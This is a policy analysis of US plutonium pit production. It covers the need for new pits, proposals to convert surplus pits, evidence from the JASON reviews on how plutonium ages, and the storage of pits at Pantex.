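Keeping existing warheads in service has required very few new pits. Scheber, who supports more production, reports that routine testing destroys one W88 pit a year. At that rate, the 31 spares from Los Alamos will last 31 years. Aging could eventually raise the need, but the current rate is far below 80 a year.

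The size of the program makes more sense as a plan to replace warheads. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that after the land-based missiles, the NNSA intends to replace all 1,900 submarine missile warheads with new ones. Making one new pit for each of the 400 silo-based Minuteman missiles would take five years at 80 a year, or about 13 years at Los Alamos's planned rate of 30. With the Navy's 1,900 included, the work would take 29 years in total at the higher rate and 77 at the lower. These figures leave out spares and assume that every replacement warhead gets a new pit. The need for a second factory therefore seems to depend heavily on what the Navy does.

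The critics doubt the benefits of both replacements. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the United States can maintain its land-based force without building new warheads, unless it wants to put more than one warhead on each missile. The letter from Congress cites a former acting head of the NNSA who said that the existing W87-0 warhead could go on the Sentinel. The Sentinel is years late, and the Air Force is considering whether it could keep the Minuteman III until 2050, so a delay to the W87-1 would not necessarily leave missiles without warheads.

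The promised gain for the Navy is insensitive high explosive. The 2023 *Bulletin* article questions how much safety this would add, because the warheads on a Trident II missile sit close to its third stage, whose propellant can detonate as readily as conventional explosive. This objection is fair for accidents in which the propellant explodes, but weaker when a warhead is away from its missile, for example during transport or at Pantex.

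Spaulding's 2025 study describes several ways to keep the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles without making new pits. The government could reuse old pits in the W87-1 and W93, keep a single warhead on each land-based missile, or extend the life of the Minuteman III. The study also covers eliminating the land-based missiles. Reusing pits is mainly a technical choice, but eliminating those missiles would be a major change in strategy that many people who favor reuse would reject.

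The critics believe that recent evidence on aging increasingly supports their view. In August 2026 the NNSA released the summary of a new JASON study, after first trying to withhold it. The summary says that pits are aging slowly and that the changes do not call their present performance into question. The Union of Concerned Scientists said in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that this cast doubt on claims that the country urgently needs new pits. But JASON also encouraged the NNSA to keep establishing the ability to make them in case problems appear later.

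Spaulding and Asplund object to the scale of the program rather than to that recommendation, writing that the study does not support a requirement for 80 pits a year, "much less 205." They also point out that the government could have the ability to make pits without deploying new designs. This suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound. Many critics could accept a small production line that kept skills alive, though the NNSA's supporters think a line too small to replace the stockpile would be a weak safeguard.

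An accident during rushed pit production could stop work for longer than a slower schedule would have taken. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ask a Scientist*, Spaulding warns that an inexperienced workforce will be using new equipment to handle dangerous material, under pressure to meet a deadline Spaulding considers arbitrary. In 2011, staff at Los Alamos mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph, risking an accidental chain reaction, and the plutonium building then shut down for several years.

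Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* reports that when members of the public challenged the basis for more production, the NNSA answered that federal law and national policy require it to pursue 80 pits a year. That explains why officials keep working toward the target, but not why 80 is the right number. Congress complained in its letter that the NNSA has never published evidence for that figure. Congress wrote the requirement and could change it.

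Opponents of the present plan disagree about what should replace it. In their letter, members of Congress ask the Energy Department to pause work on the Savannah River plant until the NNSA has a proper schedule and cost estimate. They doubt that a second site adds much resilience, because both sites would draw on the same equipment and specialists and the rest of the weapons complex has many single points of failure. The Los Alamos Study Group also thinks that two sites compete for gloveboxes and designers, but Mello called the Savannah River plant "necessary" and thinks money spent on production at Los Alamos is wasted, except for demonstration and training.

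Mello does not expect reuse to suffice indefinitely, either. The press release compares people who think Congress and the Pentagon will be content with recycling pits forever to believers in Santa Claus. This forecast is about politics and does not mean that old pits would fail. It still sets the Study Group apart from the Union of Concerned Scientists, although the two often appear together as opponents of the same program. The Study Group mainly criticizes where and how the government is making pits, while the Union objects to making them at scale at all.

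### Convert the surplus so that it cannot return

People who want lasting arms reductions worry that other governments could reasonably conclude from the pits stored at Pantex that the United States could partly undo its reductions. They argue that converting the surplus plutonium, for example by oxidizing the metal and then burying it as waste or using it as reactor fuel, would reassure those governments more than a promise not to reuse it, which a later president could withdraw.

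For some years, disposing of the plutonium was close to official policy. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed that each would dispose of large amounts of plutonium from its weapons program. Russia withdrew from the agreement on October 8, 2025, though CSIS judges that the agreement was "already essentially dead" by then.

The United States has had trouble making new pits, which strengthens the case for conversion. If the government converted all of the estimated 10,800 or more surplus pits, a factory making 80 a year would need at least 135 years to replace them, and one making 205 a year would need more than 50. Conversion would therefore limit how fast the arsenal could grow, even if the country builds the factories. The need for many other warhead parts would also limit growth.

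Conversion need not conflict with new production. Eleven days after proposing to give industry plutonium from pits, Danly ordered the review of pit production and warned of the risks of delaying it. The two memos show that one person can want fewer old pits and more new ones, though Danly's aim was energy supply rather than disarmament. Supporters of modernization might even find it easier to give up the surplus once a factory is working, because they would no longer need it as a fallback.

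By number alone, the government could convert every surplus pit and still have plenty of others to reuse. It appears to keep 8,000 to 9,000 spare pits for defense, more than two for every warhead in the stockpile. But a warhead needs a pit of a suitable design, and how many pits there are of each design is secret.

That uncertainty explains some of the friction between opponents of new production and supporters of conversion. The Democrats in Congress who objected to Danly's proposal wanted to keep any pit that might spare the country from making a new one. Supporters of lasting reductions could argue that the reserve became so large because the country kept every pit in case it proved useful. One compromise would be to decide which designs could serve in future warheads and convert the rest first.

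Opponents can answer that the country could not quickly replace the pits it converted. If pits aged faster than expected, or the factories failed again, officials might regret destroying spares. Because Russia has withdrawn, the United States would also be acting alone, without the assurance that an equal amount of Russian plutonium was leaving weapon use. Both objections apply more strongly to pits that the government keeps for defense than to pits it has already declared it will never use.

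### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about strategy, so measuring how plutonium ages will not settle it. People who want more warheads on missiles will need more pits, however well the old ones have aged. Spaulding and Asplund think that accelerated production will encourage an arms race and conflicts with US obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scheber cites the same treaty for a contrary point, that the United States is the only nuclear weapon state belonging to it that cannot produce a new warhead.

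Other parts of the dispute depend on evidence:

- **Aging:** Will pits made before 1990 still work in the second half of this century, and how confident can anyone be? Long lifetimes would support reuse and give the country more time to build a factory.
- **Storage:** Are the pits at Pantex in good enough condition to use? Most evidence about aging concerns the plutonium itself, but a pit can also suffer from corrosion or a damaged shell.
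- **Fit:** Can an old pit meet the requirements of a new or refurbished warhead with enough performance margin? If it can't, a large reserve may be of little use, and the government must either make new pits or relax the requirements.
- **Verification:** Could another country confirm how many warheads and pits the United States has taken out of use? Without some way to check, even sincere reductions may not reassure anyone.
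- **Permanence:** Can the government convert thousands of pits at an acceptable cost, and how difficult would it be to turn the material back into weapons? The case for conversion depends on an answer better than the program's record so far, since most of the surplus is still waiting.

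## Whether pits made before 1990 still perform

JASON reviews in 2006, 2019 and 2026 found no sign that aging plutonium threatens the performance of current US warheads. It is harder to say whether the same pits will still work at 80 to 100 years old, the age the NNSA expects reused pits to reach before their warheads leave service. The best public estimates suggest that most types will, but those estimates date from 2006, and scientists have since detected some previously unseen effects of aging.

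The oldest pits in the stockpile date from 1978, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018), and Rocky Flats made its last ones in 1989. Stockpile pits are therefore about 37 to 48 years old, apart from the few that Los Alamos made later. The NNSA expects their average age to reach about 50 in 2030. Many of the pits stored at Pantex are probably older, since they came from warheads that the military retired first, but no figures for their ages seem to be public.

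### How plutonium changes with age

Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. At that rate, about 0.14 percent of the isotope decays in 50 years, or roughly 4 grams in a pit containing 3 kilograms of plutonium. This loss would barely matter by itself, but each decay also damages the surrounding metal.

When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it ejects an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and becomes uranium-235. The two fly apart through the crystal and, by Spaulding's account, knock about 2,500 atoms out of place. About 90 percent of those atoms return to normal positions within a fraction of a second, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012). Heat helps repair some of the remaining damage, a process called annealing. Decays displace each atom about once every ten years on average, so an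 average atom in a 50-year-old pit has been displaced about five times.

Damage of this kind worried scientists because plutonium changes its crystal structure unusually easily. Pits use the delta form, which is ductile and easy to machine, and a little gallium keeps it from changing at room temperature. The alternative, the alpha form, is brittle and much denser. Gallium does not make the delta form permanently stable, but Spaulding cites calculations that this form would take 10,000 years or more to break down at ordinary temperatures. Radiation may help preserve it by breaking up the small pockets of plutonium-gallium compound that form as the alloy starts to separate.

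The alpha particles pick up electrons and become helium. Marvin Adams, who then ran the NNSA's weapons programs, said in Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023) that 50 years' worth of helium, at room temperature and pressure, would take up as much space as the plutonium itself. The decay rate above puts it closer to twice that. Inside the metal, however, the helium stays under pressure in bubbles. Livermore's microscope images show that the bubbles stop growing at 1 to 2 nanometers across, although their number increases with age.

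Void swelling would be much worse. In some metals inside nuclear reactors, the gaps left by displaced atoms merge into holes, and the metal suddenly expands. Los Alamos scientists once thought this could begin in plutonium after 10 to 100 years. Nobody has observed it in plutonium, and *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's 2006 review, gave a reason to think it will never happen. An extra atom wedged into the delta crystal expands it by less than a missing atom shrinks it, which is the opposite of what happens in metals that swell.

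The largest change in a pit's composition comes from plutonium-241, which makes up about 0.5 percent of the alloy and decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.4 years. After 50 years about 91 percent of it has decayed, so americium has replaced about 0.45 percent of the pit's plutonium. That is about three times the loss of plutonium-239 over the same period. Americium fissions less readily than plutonium, but physicists can calculate the effect accurately, and the buildup of americium slows as the plutonium-241 runs out. Hemley and colleagues concluded that if changes in composition were the only form of aging, pits would last several hundred to more than a thousand years.

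Scientists know least about how old plutonium behaves during an implosion. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the main worries are that brittle plutonium might break into fragments as it implodes and that the boost gas would then fail to ignite. In laboratory tests, aged plutonium is stronger and less ductile than new plutonium, but these tests stretch the metal slowly, whereas high explosive compresses it extremely fast. JASON found in 2006 that the relevance of the slow tests to nuclear performance was still unclear.

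Some properties may also change faster than the decay rate alone suggests. Migliori (2016), in *In Their Own Words*, described a Los Alamos technique that makes a plutonium sample ring and measures its frequencies precisely enough to detect changes within hours. After about eight years at room temperature, the metal's resistance to compression was changing by 0.2 percent a year, roughly 70 times the rate of decay. Migliori thought this was probably because each decay briefly melts about a million atoms, which then solidify imperfectly. The small fraction of atoms that decay is therefore a poor guide to how much a pit has aged, although this rate of change may not last for decades and doesn't translate directly into a loss of explosive yield.

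### What "pit lifetime" means

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the end of a pit's lifetime as the point when aging causes an unacceptable loss of performance margin in a given weapon. The lifetime therefore depends on the warhead as well as the plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that the secondary fails completely if the primary's output falls below the minimum.

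The weapons laboratories compare the margin, M, with the total uncertainty in their calculations, U. To certify a warhead each year, they need M to be greater than U. In the simplest case, scientists know how fast aging reduces the margin, and the uncertainty stays the same. If the margin starts at M₀ and shrinks by S each year, the lifetime T is:

T = (M₀ − U) / S

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a primary starts with a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 5, and loses 0.04 units of margin a year. Its pit would have a lifetime of 125 years, the time it takes the margin to fall to the level of the uncertainty. Another primary with identical plutonium but a starting margin of 7 would reach that limit after 50 years. If scientists could not rule out a loss of 0.06 units a year, they would have to plan for lifetimes of about 83 and 33 years. Research that rules out the faster loss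 can therefore extend the assessed lifetime of a pit that has not changed.

Real lifetimes are harder to estimate because the uncertainty also grows with age. Hemley and colleagues noted that different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes for warheads whose margins barely exceed their uncertainty. Aging matters much less for warheads with large margins, which JASON expected to stay large for more than a century.

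Whether an old pit is good enough also depends on military requirements, so a pit could be adequate for one mission and not for another. An enemy might try to disable an incoming warhead with a burst of neutrons, which can send a shock through the pit. Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, and Siegfried Hecker, a former director, told Physics Today in 2018 that they were concerned about how aged pits would perform under such radiation. A burst that left a new pit undamaged could conceivably destroy an old one.

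The NNSA can sometimes offset aging by increasing the margin, usually with more tritium in the boost gas, which raises the primary's output. Frank von Hippel suggested this to Physics Today as a way to extend pit lifetimes. Adams replied that the NNSA had already used it and that it works only once. The laboratories can also change the high explosive, but each change takes a warhead further from the design they proved in underground tests.

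### The 2006 estimates

Livermore and Los Alamos began a joint study of aging in 1997. They tested plutonium from pits 15 to 44 years old, along with samples artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years. In 2006 the laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60 years.

JASON reviewed the laboratories' work on pit aging as they were finishing it. The evidence came from past underground nuclear tests with pits of different ages, experiments on plutonium, and computer simulations of primaries. Some of the test measurements were accurate to within 1 to 3 percent. JASON found no evidence in the test measurements of any aging process that would harm the stockpile within a century.

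Its main conclusion was that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years." Types with minimum lifetimes of 100 years or less had "clear mitigation paths," meaning that the laboratories had proposed or begun measures to deal with the problem. The public version doesn't identify these types or give their lifetimes.

JASON recommended that the laboratories' report give a minimum pit life of more than 100 years, but the laboratories kept their figure of 85. The NNSA published both figures in an announcement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). Two years later, the secretaries of energy and defense put the best estimate of minimum pit life at 85 to 100 years, depending on the warhead. These figures are all minimums, so pits will not necessarily fail at 85 or 100 years.

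The estimates have two important weaknesses. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, and GAO points out that pits now in the stockpile are older than any evaluated in earlier tests. JASON also thought there was "much work to be done" on the strength of plutonium under the conditions that matter most for a pit.

Some people with access to the classified work were less confident than JASON. Wallace said Los Alamos disagreed "significantly" with the findings, partly because aging also affects how plutonium interacts with other parts of the weapon. Hecker said scientists at the two laboratories had been under pressure to agree, which left important questions unresolved. He also said Los Alamos researchers had since reinterpreted some underground test results in a way that suggested the lifetimes needed revising.

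Outsiders cannot check these objections because the evidence is secret. Los Alamos stood to gain from new pit production, although Hecker had stepped down as director two decades earlier. The objections are a good reason to treat the 100-year figure as provisional. They are weaker evidence of a serious problem, because JASON reviewed the subject again in 2019 and 2026 without reporting one.

### Plutonium aged in the laboratory

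No 150-year-old plutonium exists to test, so researchers at Livermore made plutonium that ages faster. They added 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, so the mixture accumulated radiation damage 16 times as fast as ordinary weapon-grade plutonium. They also kept it warmer than naturally aged samples to speed up annealing. By 2012, samples about 11 years old had reached an equivalent age of 150 years.

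The researchers measured changes in length to within 0.1 micrometers, weighed other samples in liquid to find their density, and pulled samples apart to test their strength. They found no void swelling and projected that the metal would expand by 0.25 percent in volume over a century, or less than 0.1 percent in length. This fits the earlier paper *Physical Property Changes in Plutonium from Accelerated Aging using Pu-238 Enrichment*, in which Chung, Choi and colleagues measured an expansion of 0.15 to 0.17 percent after the equivalent of 60 years.

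The plutonium grew stronger with age, though much more slowly after about the first 20 years, and it became less ductile. Pat Allen, who led the aging study, said the results showed "no alarming trends" and could save the country tens of billions of dollars on a new factory in the near term. Allen still wanted the country to keep some ability to make pits in case of a surprise. According to Spaulding, Livermore reported similar results in 2015, when its oldest samples had reached an equivalent age of 200 years.

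Los Alamos objected to drawing conclusions about whole weapons from this work. In comments published by the Los Alamos Study Group, the laboratory wrote that the lifetime of a pit and the lifetime of plutonium are "two different things entirely," and that Livermore had tested only small samples. A pit also contains other metals and has joints and surfaces that can deteriorate. In 2006, the NNSA had similarly listed aging explosives, corrosion and newly discovered defects among the other things that could limit a warhead's life.

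Accelerated aging may also differ from natural aging. Some kinds of radiation damage depend on how quickly the radiation arrives, and different repair processes speed up at different temperatures. Researchers can check for this by keeping samples at several temperatures and comparing them with naturally aged metal, but for now only up to the age of the oldest natural samples, which GAO gave as 65 years in 2024.

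Livermore's work is strong evidence that the plutonium will not suddenly swell or fall apart, but much weaker evidence about small changes in how a pit implodes.

New pits might age differently from old ones. Rocky Flats cast plutonium, then rolled and pressed it into shape, while a modern factory might cast it close to its final form. Most of the aging tests up to 2012 used Rocky Flats metal. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory noted that scientists might need separate studies to make sure new pits would age as well as the old ones.

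### Why JASON called for production in 2019

In 2018 an NNSA advisory committee found that the agency was giving too little priority to research on aging. JASON reached the same conclusion in a short November 2019 letter, which the NNSA (2020) sent to Congress the following April. Congress had asked for a broader study, but JASON could not finish one in a single summer, so it began by reviewing developments since 2006.

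JASON wrote that current assessments did not "indicate any impending issues for the stockpile," but it was concerned that the laboratories' computer models might be unreliable for older pits. It asked for experiments on how aged plutonium compresses and how strong it is under the pressures in a weapon, and suggested subcritical experiments comparing new and aged pits.

In the same letter, JASON urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" because rebuilding facilities and expertise would take time. Even if everything went well, JASON expected some pits in the stockpile to be 80 years old before the government could replace them. It added that reusing pits might solve other problems but would not reduce the age of their plutonium.

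JASON's letter helped the NNSA argue for production, but the plan to make 80 pits a year came earlier. Spaulding traces it to 2009 and 2010 and notes that Congress had adopted the target by 2015. The letter did not endorse a particular number of pits. Its unclassified text also did not revise the 2006 lifetimes, so the letter is best read as advice to prepare for a problem that JASON had not found.

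### The ten-year research plan

Congress responded by ordering the NNSA to produce a research program, and the agency submitted its *Research Program Plan for Plutonium and Pit Aging* in September 2021. The plan aims to produce models of each warhead type that account for a pit's age, so that the NNSA can predict lifetimes with more confidence. The laboratories will compare new and old plutonium, extend their collection of artificially aged samples, and observe how the metal behaves under explosive pressure. One Los Alamos facility, for example, can use a proton beam to take a series of images of plutonium as explosives drive it.

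GAO estimated that the research would cost about $1 billion from fiscal 2021 through 2030, excluding new facilities. That is about a fifth of what the NNSA requested for plutonium work in fiscal 2027 alone. With so much money at stake in production, the research looks like good value even if it only refines the timetable.

The plan is difficult for outsiders to judge. A campaign group requested it in July 2021, and the NNSA (2024) released a censored copy almost three years later. Tri-Valley CAREs complained in *NNSA Delays Urgent Research on Plutonium Pit Aging* that the agency had blacked out 40 percent of it, including the references.

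Congress has since made the plan's milestones a legal requirement. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*, the NNSA must arrange reviews every two years and seek a JASON assessment by 2030. By October 1, 2031, it must tell Congress whether it has met the milestones and explain any it has missed.

### What JASON found in 2026

Only a two-page summary of JASON's latest study, dated March 25, 2026, is public. JASON found that pits are aging slowly and raised no doubt about their present performance. It also reported that tests before 2010 on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had found no deterioration in the properties that matter for weapons, but that after 2010 scientists began to see some effects in both stockpile-age and artificially aged metal. The summary doesn't identify these effects or give their size. It also gives no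 new lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the 2006 estimate of more than 100 years for most pit types.

JASON advises continuing to establish pit production, which "may be needed" if problems appear later. This advice is less urgent than its 2019 call to act "as expeditiously as possible." It is consistent with the finding about slow aging, since a country can want the ability to replace pits before it needs to use it.

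Spaulding, in the Union of Concerned Scientists statement, described the JASON summary as finding that aging "doesn't pose a risk" to the existing stockpile. JASON's conclusion was narrower. It covered present performance and left future performance to further research. The NNSA also can't cite the summary as evidence that current pits need urgent replacement.

JASON warned about some of the statistical methods scientists use to estimate aging, calling analyses of historical data "multivariate, difficult, and risky" when the original work was not designed to identify a particular effect. This warning probably applies to underground tests, which were limited in number and differed in many ways besides the age of the pit. An analyst could easily mistake the effect of another difference for aging, or miss a real effect of aging.

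JASON wants thorough documentation and rigorous outside review before officials use new statistical analyses to make major decisions. It may have been thinking of the kind of reinterpretation Hecker described at Los Alamos, though the summary doesn't name any analysis. The same caution applies to reassuring results, including the underground test analyses behind the 2006 estimates.

By fiscal 2030 the NNSA should have an updated assessment of how margin and uncertainty change with pit age in each type of warhead. JASON considers the work on track if the agency gives it enough money and priority. The results should show which warheads have plenty of margin left and which might need new pits first. They should also reduce the disagreement over whether changes in strength and compressibility matter during an implosion.

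Delays to a new underground facility in Nevada will limit what the 2030 assessment can settle. The facility will include Scorpius, an accelerator that can produce images of plutonium in the final stages of an implosion. JASON wants experiments there before fiscal 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

### Whether 80 to 100 years is too old

The NNSA's 2021 estimate that reused pits would be 80 to 100 years old at the end of their service falls near the limits of the published lifetimes. The figures measure different things:

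| Assessment | Age | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates before 2006 | 45 to 60 years | Pit lifetime |
| Livermore and Los Alamos, 2006 | At least 85 years | Minimum lifetime for most pits |
| JASON, 2006 | More than 100 years | Minimum lifetime for most types of primary |
| Livermore, 2012 | Equivalent of 150 years | Metal samples with no void swelling |
| Livermore, 2015 | Equivalent of 200 years | Metal samples with no void swelling |
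| NNSA, 2021 | 80 to 100 years | Expected age of reused pits when their warheads retire |

If JASON was right in 2006, most types of pit should last through the whole range, but the laboratories' more cautious minimum covers only the first five years of it. A pit made in 1980, for example, would reach the laboratories' minimum of 85 years in 2065 and turn 100 in 2080. It might still work in 2080, but the laboratories have not publicly said that it will.

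Adams has put the NNSA's doubt more simply: "No one has ever seen a 90-year-old pit." This is true but not decisive on its own, because it would apply to any component that lasts longer than people have been making it. Artificial aging gives scientists some evidence about those later years. Reuse raises a more specific difficulty, because the 2006 lifetimes applied to pits in their original warheads. Moving a pit to a different warhead can change its margin, and the pit keeps aging in storage.

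There is probably time to get better evidence. The oldest stockpile pits will not reach 85 until 2063, so the 2030 assessment should arrive more than three decades earlier. Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told Physics Today that the NNSA should complete a more definitive lifetime estimate before starting mass production. The main drawback of waiting would be that, if construction stops, the NNSA expects it to restart slowly. The agency could avoid much of that delay by keeping a smaller project going during the research.

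Better estimates of pit lifetime could also change how large the factory needs to be. In a steady state, the number of new pits needed each year is the size of the stockpile divided by the lifetime of a pit. For 3,748 warheads, a lifetime of 85 years would require about 44 new pits a year, 100 years would require 37, and 150 years would require 25. Donald Cook, a former head of the NNSA's weapons programs, calculated about 40 a year for a 100-year lifetime. But he said the rate would have to be close to 60 to reach a steady state within 30 years, because the country had made so few pits since 1989.

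## Whether storage has kept the pits fit for use

Storage can damage a pit in ways unrelated to radioactive aging. Moist air and chemicals from the packaging can corrode its metal shell, and if the shell fails, it exposes the plutonium inside. By 2005 Pantex had moved nearly all of its pits into sealed containers that guard against this, but by 2021 about one pit in seven was in an older type of container that does not. The NNSA says its inspections have found no problems, but it has not published results that show how many of the pits could still be used in a warhead.

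Most of the public evidence comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews safety at Pantex and similar sites. The Board's job is to protect workers and the public, so it has looked mainly at containers and buildings, not at whether a pit would still perform in a weapon.

### The drum and the sealed insert

The older container, the AL-R8, is a drum with a one-inch vent hole. Celotex, a fiberboard made of sugar cane, paper, starch and wax, holds the pit in the middle and cushions it. In a letter and staff report, DNFSB (2022) explained that this fiberboard can contain a lot of moisture and chlorides, which help many metals corrode. Heat and radiation also break it down over time. Hruby (2022), who then headed the NNSA, acknowledged that gases from the packing had noticeably rusted some drums and might set off reactions that damage pits.

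A pit's shell resists corrosion and has rarely failed. But the Safety Board pointed out in 1999 that most pits had been kept in the sealed atmosphere of a warhead, so their record was weak evidence of how they would hold up in a vented drum.

The newer container uses the same kind of drum and packing but adds a bolted stainless steel vessel, called a sealed insert. The insert surrounds the pit with inert gas, which does not react with metal, and would trap any plutonium that escaped from a broken shell. Pantex had earlier tried the AT-400A, a container that workers welded shut, but packed only 18 pits in it before choosing the bolted insert, which was cheaper and quicker to handle.

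The insert depends on its own materials lasting. In a review that Connery (2023) sent to the NNSA as chair of the Safety Board, the Board's staff examined records of a batch of inserts that Pantex bought in 2016. They found that the plant's contractor could not show that the foreign laboratories that tested the steel and copper gaskets were accredited. The contractor argued that leak and drop tests had already proved the containers sound. The staff replied that such tests do not show how well a metal will resist corrosion over many years. They did not report any failed inserts.

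### The first repackaging campaign

The weapons laboratories warned in 1995 and 1997 that pits could corrode in unsealed drums, and recommended that no pit stay in one for long. By then the Energy Department had sent many pits from Rocky Flats to Pantex, where they were likely to remain for years. The drums stood in magazines ventilated with outside air.

In August 1999 the Safety Board issued Recommendation 99-1, calling for safer storage, and the department promised to put every pit at Pantex into a sealed insert. Bodman (2005), the energy secretary, told the Board that Pantex had repackaged more than 97 percent of the pits in the department's plan by June 30, 2005. DNFSB (2005) closed the recommendation that September, noting that the plant had met or beaten its target of 200 pits a month for several years. At that rate, repackaging the roughly 12,000 pits in the unofficial 1999 count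 would take five years, about as long as the campaign lasted.

Sealing a pit stops further exposure but cannot reverse existing corrosion. A pit removed from a warhead in 1993 and placed in an insert in 2003 could have spent ten years in a vented drum, with no climate control for much of that time. Thousands of pits now in good containers may have a similar history.

The Board also worried about pits that would arrive later, and it urged the department to limit how long those pits could stay in unsealed drums. In 2006 the laboratories set a limit of 24 months, with longer stays requiring their approval. The laboratories dropped the limit in 2014.

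### The return of unsealed pits

Between 2014 and 2021 the share of pits in unsealed containers rose from 8 to 14 percent, while the total inventory grew by 10 percent. Taking the 2014 inventory as 100 shows how the two changes combine:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pits in unsealed containers | 8 | About 15 |
| All other pits | 92 | About 95 |
| Total | 100 | 110 |

The number of unsealed pits therefore nearly doubled, accounting for about three quarters of the growth in the inventory. If Pantex held 15,000 to 18,500 pits, about 2,100 to 2,600 were unsealed by 2021. All of these were in climate-controlled buildings in Zone 12, the production area, since every pit in the Zone 4 magazines had a sealed insert.

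Some pits are reasonably kept in unsealed drums for a short time, such as just after workers remove them from a warhead or just before they install them in one. The Safety Board's staff did not think this could explain why 14 percent of the inventory was in unsealed drums. Many of the pits were of types that no current life extension program was using. Pantex had dismantled warheads, put the pits in unsealed drums and left them there.

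The contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, told the staff that it was meeting only about 10 percent of its annual repackaging goals because the work lacked funding and priority. It also cited the laboratories' decision to drop the 24-month limit and an apparent shortage of outer drums. The contractor argued that the plant was still keeping the promises made after 1999, because those applied only to Zone 4. The staff disagreed because the department's plan had covered all pits stored at Pantex.

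Two cases suggest that the problem went beyond money. The plant's safety analysis stated that certain higher-risk older pits were always in sealed inserts, but the staff found several that were not. The contractor responded that it could delete the statement because no safety requirement depended on it. In 2017, workers had found rusted outer drums around some sealed inserts. They moved the pits into unsealed drums while engineers investigated, and the pits were still there when the staff did its review.

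### What the NNSA answered

The Safety Board sent its findings to the NNSA in January 2022 and asked for an explanation and a plan. Hruby replied in June:

| The Board's request | The NNSA's answer |
|---|---|
| Explain the slow repackaging | Repairs to fire seals interrupted the work in 2013, and the rusted drums interrupted it in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 and 2021 the plant moved staff to weapons production, the pandemic caused delays, and other jobs needed the same rooms. |
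| Justify dropping the 24-month limit | The limit had no clear quantitative basis, and the plant had struggled to meet it from the start. Better cleaning of pit surfaces and climate-controlled rooms now reduce the risk. |
| Give a plan and schedule | Pantex would set aside two bays for the work and begin reducing the backlog in fiscal 2024. By the end of fiscal 2026 it would repackage the pits in its inventory that had no near-term use. |
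| Deal with the shortage of parts | There was no shortage in fiscal 2022, and the plant would plan its purchases each year. |
| Improve the process | Pits with no near-term use would go straight from the weapons bay to the packaging bay. |

Hruby wrote that both kinds of container met all requirements and that there was "no safety concern" with either. But she conceded that the laboratories had not worked out how likely a pit in an unsealed drum was to become damaged as it aged, or how much a sealed insert would lower the risk. The old time limit may have been arbitrary, but the NNSA had no better calculation to support having no limit. The agency based its assurance on routine inspections of a sample of pits and containers, and Hruby did not give the sample size.

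The schedule was realistic if the work had priority. At the pace of the early 2000s, Pantex could have cleared the backlog in about a year. It has also been dismantling few warheads, so fewer pits should be arriving from dismantlement.

Progress since then is hard to measure. NNSA's *PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), a review of the company that took over the plant in late 2024, mentions that a team "completed pit repackaging efforts ahead of schedule" in fiscal 2025. It gives no numbers, so the team may have finished the backlog or only that year's share of it. NNSA does not seem to have announced whether Pantex met the deadline, which passed on September 30, 2026, or what share of pits is still unsealed.

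### Aging buildings and a delayed replacement

Containers matter more when the building around them is in poor condition. In 2013 the Department of Energy's Inspector General found that warehouses holding pits and complete weapons were deteriorating and needed repairs. The security system in Pantex's Zone 4 dated from the 1990s and was due for refurbishment. Plant officials warned that without improvements they might not be able to keep nuclear materials safe and secure.

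The latest inspection, in April 2026, was more encouraging. A Safety Board inspector accompanied engineers through a few storage buildings and saw only limited cracking in the concrete and no apparent water intrusion, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 10, 2026* (2026). Water would be a particular concern in Zone 4, where drums have already rusted. The inspector judged these buildings fit for continued use, but the visit covered too few to show whether Pantex has repaired all the problems found in 2013.

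The NNSA has exempted these buildings from federal rules that require a written analysis of nuclear hazards and binding controls based on it. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026) doesn't name the exempt area, but its description fits Zone 4. Managers told the inspectors that most existing practices would continue until the contractor worked out how to apply the exemption. In the meantime, the contractor will no longer declare violations of the old safety requirements there. It must still analyze explosive hazards under a separate standard.

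A second proposal would end the requirement to reassess earthquakes, storms and other natural hazards every ten years for existing nuclear buildings. The NNSA's field office endorsed it in March 2026, citing the buildings' strong construction, the area's stable seismic conditions and the adequacy of the current inspections, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026). But the Safety Board's staff were still trying to establish whether the first exemption would let the contractor stop those inspections in the storage area. If it does, the field office will have endorsed ending the reassessments partly because of inspections that are no longer required there.

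The NNSA has wanted to replace the storage area for more than a decade. Jacobson (2014), in *Plans for New Pantex Pit Storage Facility Moving Forward Again*, reported that the NNSA's local office had just asked for formal approval of the need for a new building. The building was originally expected to cost $179 million to $714 million and be finished in September 2024. The Department of Energy later listed the project as on hold because the NNSA's budget had no money for it. In fiscal 2024 the contractor finished a business case for reviving it, according to NNSA's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2024). In June 2025 the project was still in the earliest phase GAO uses to track such projects.

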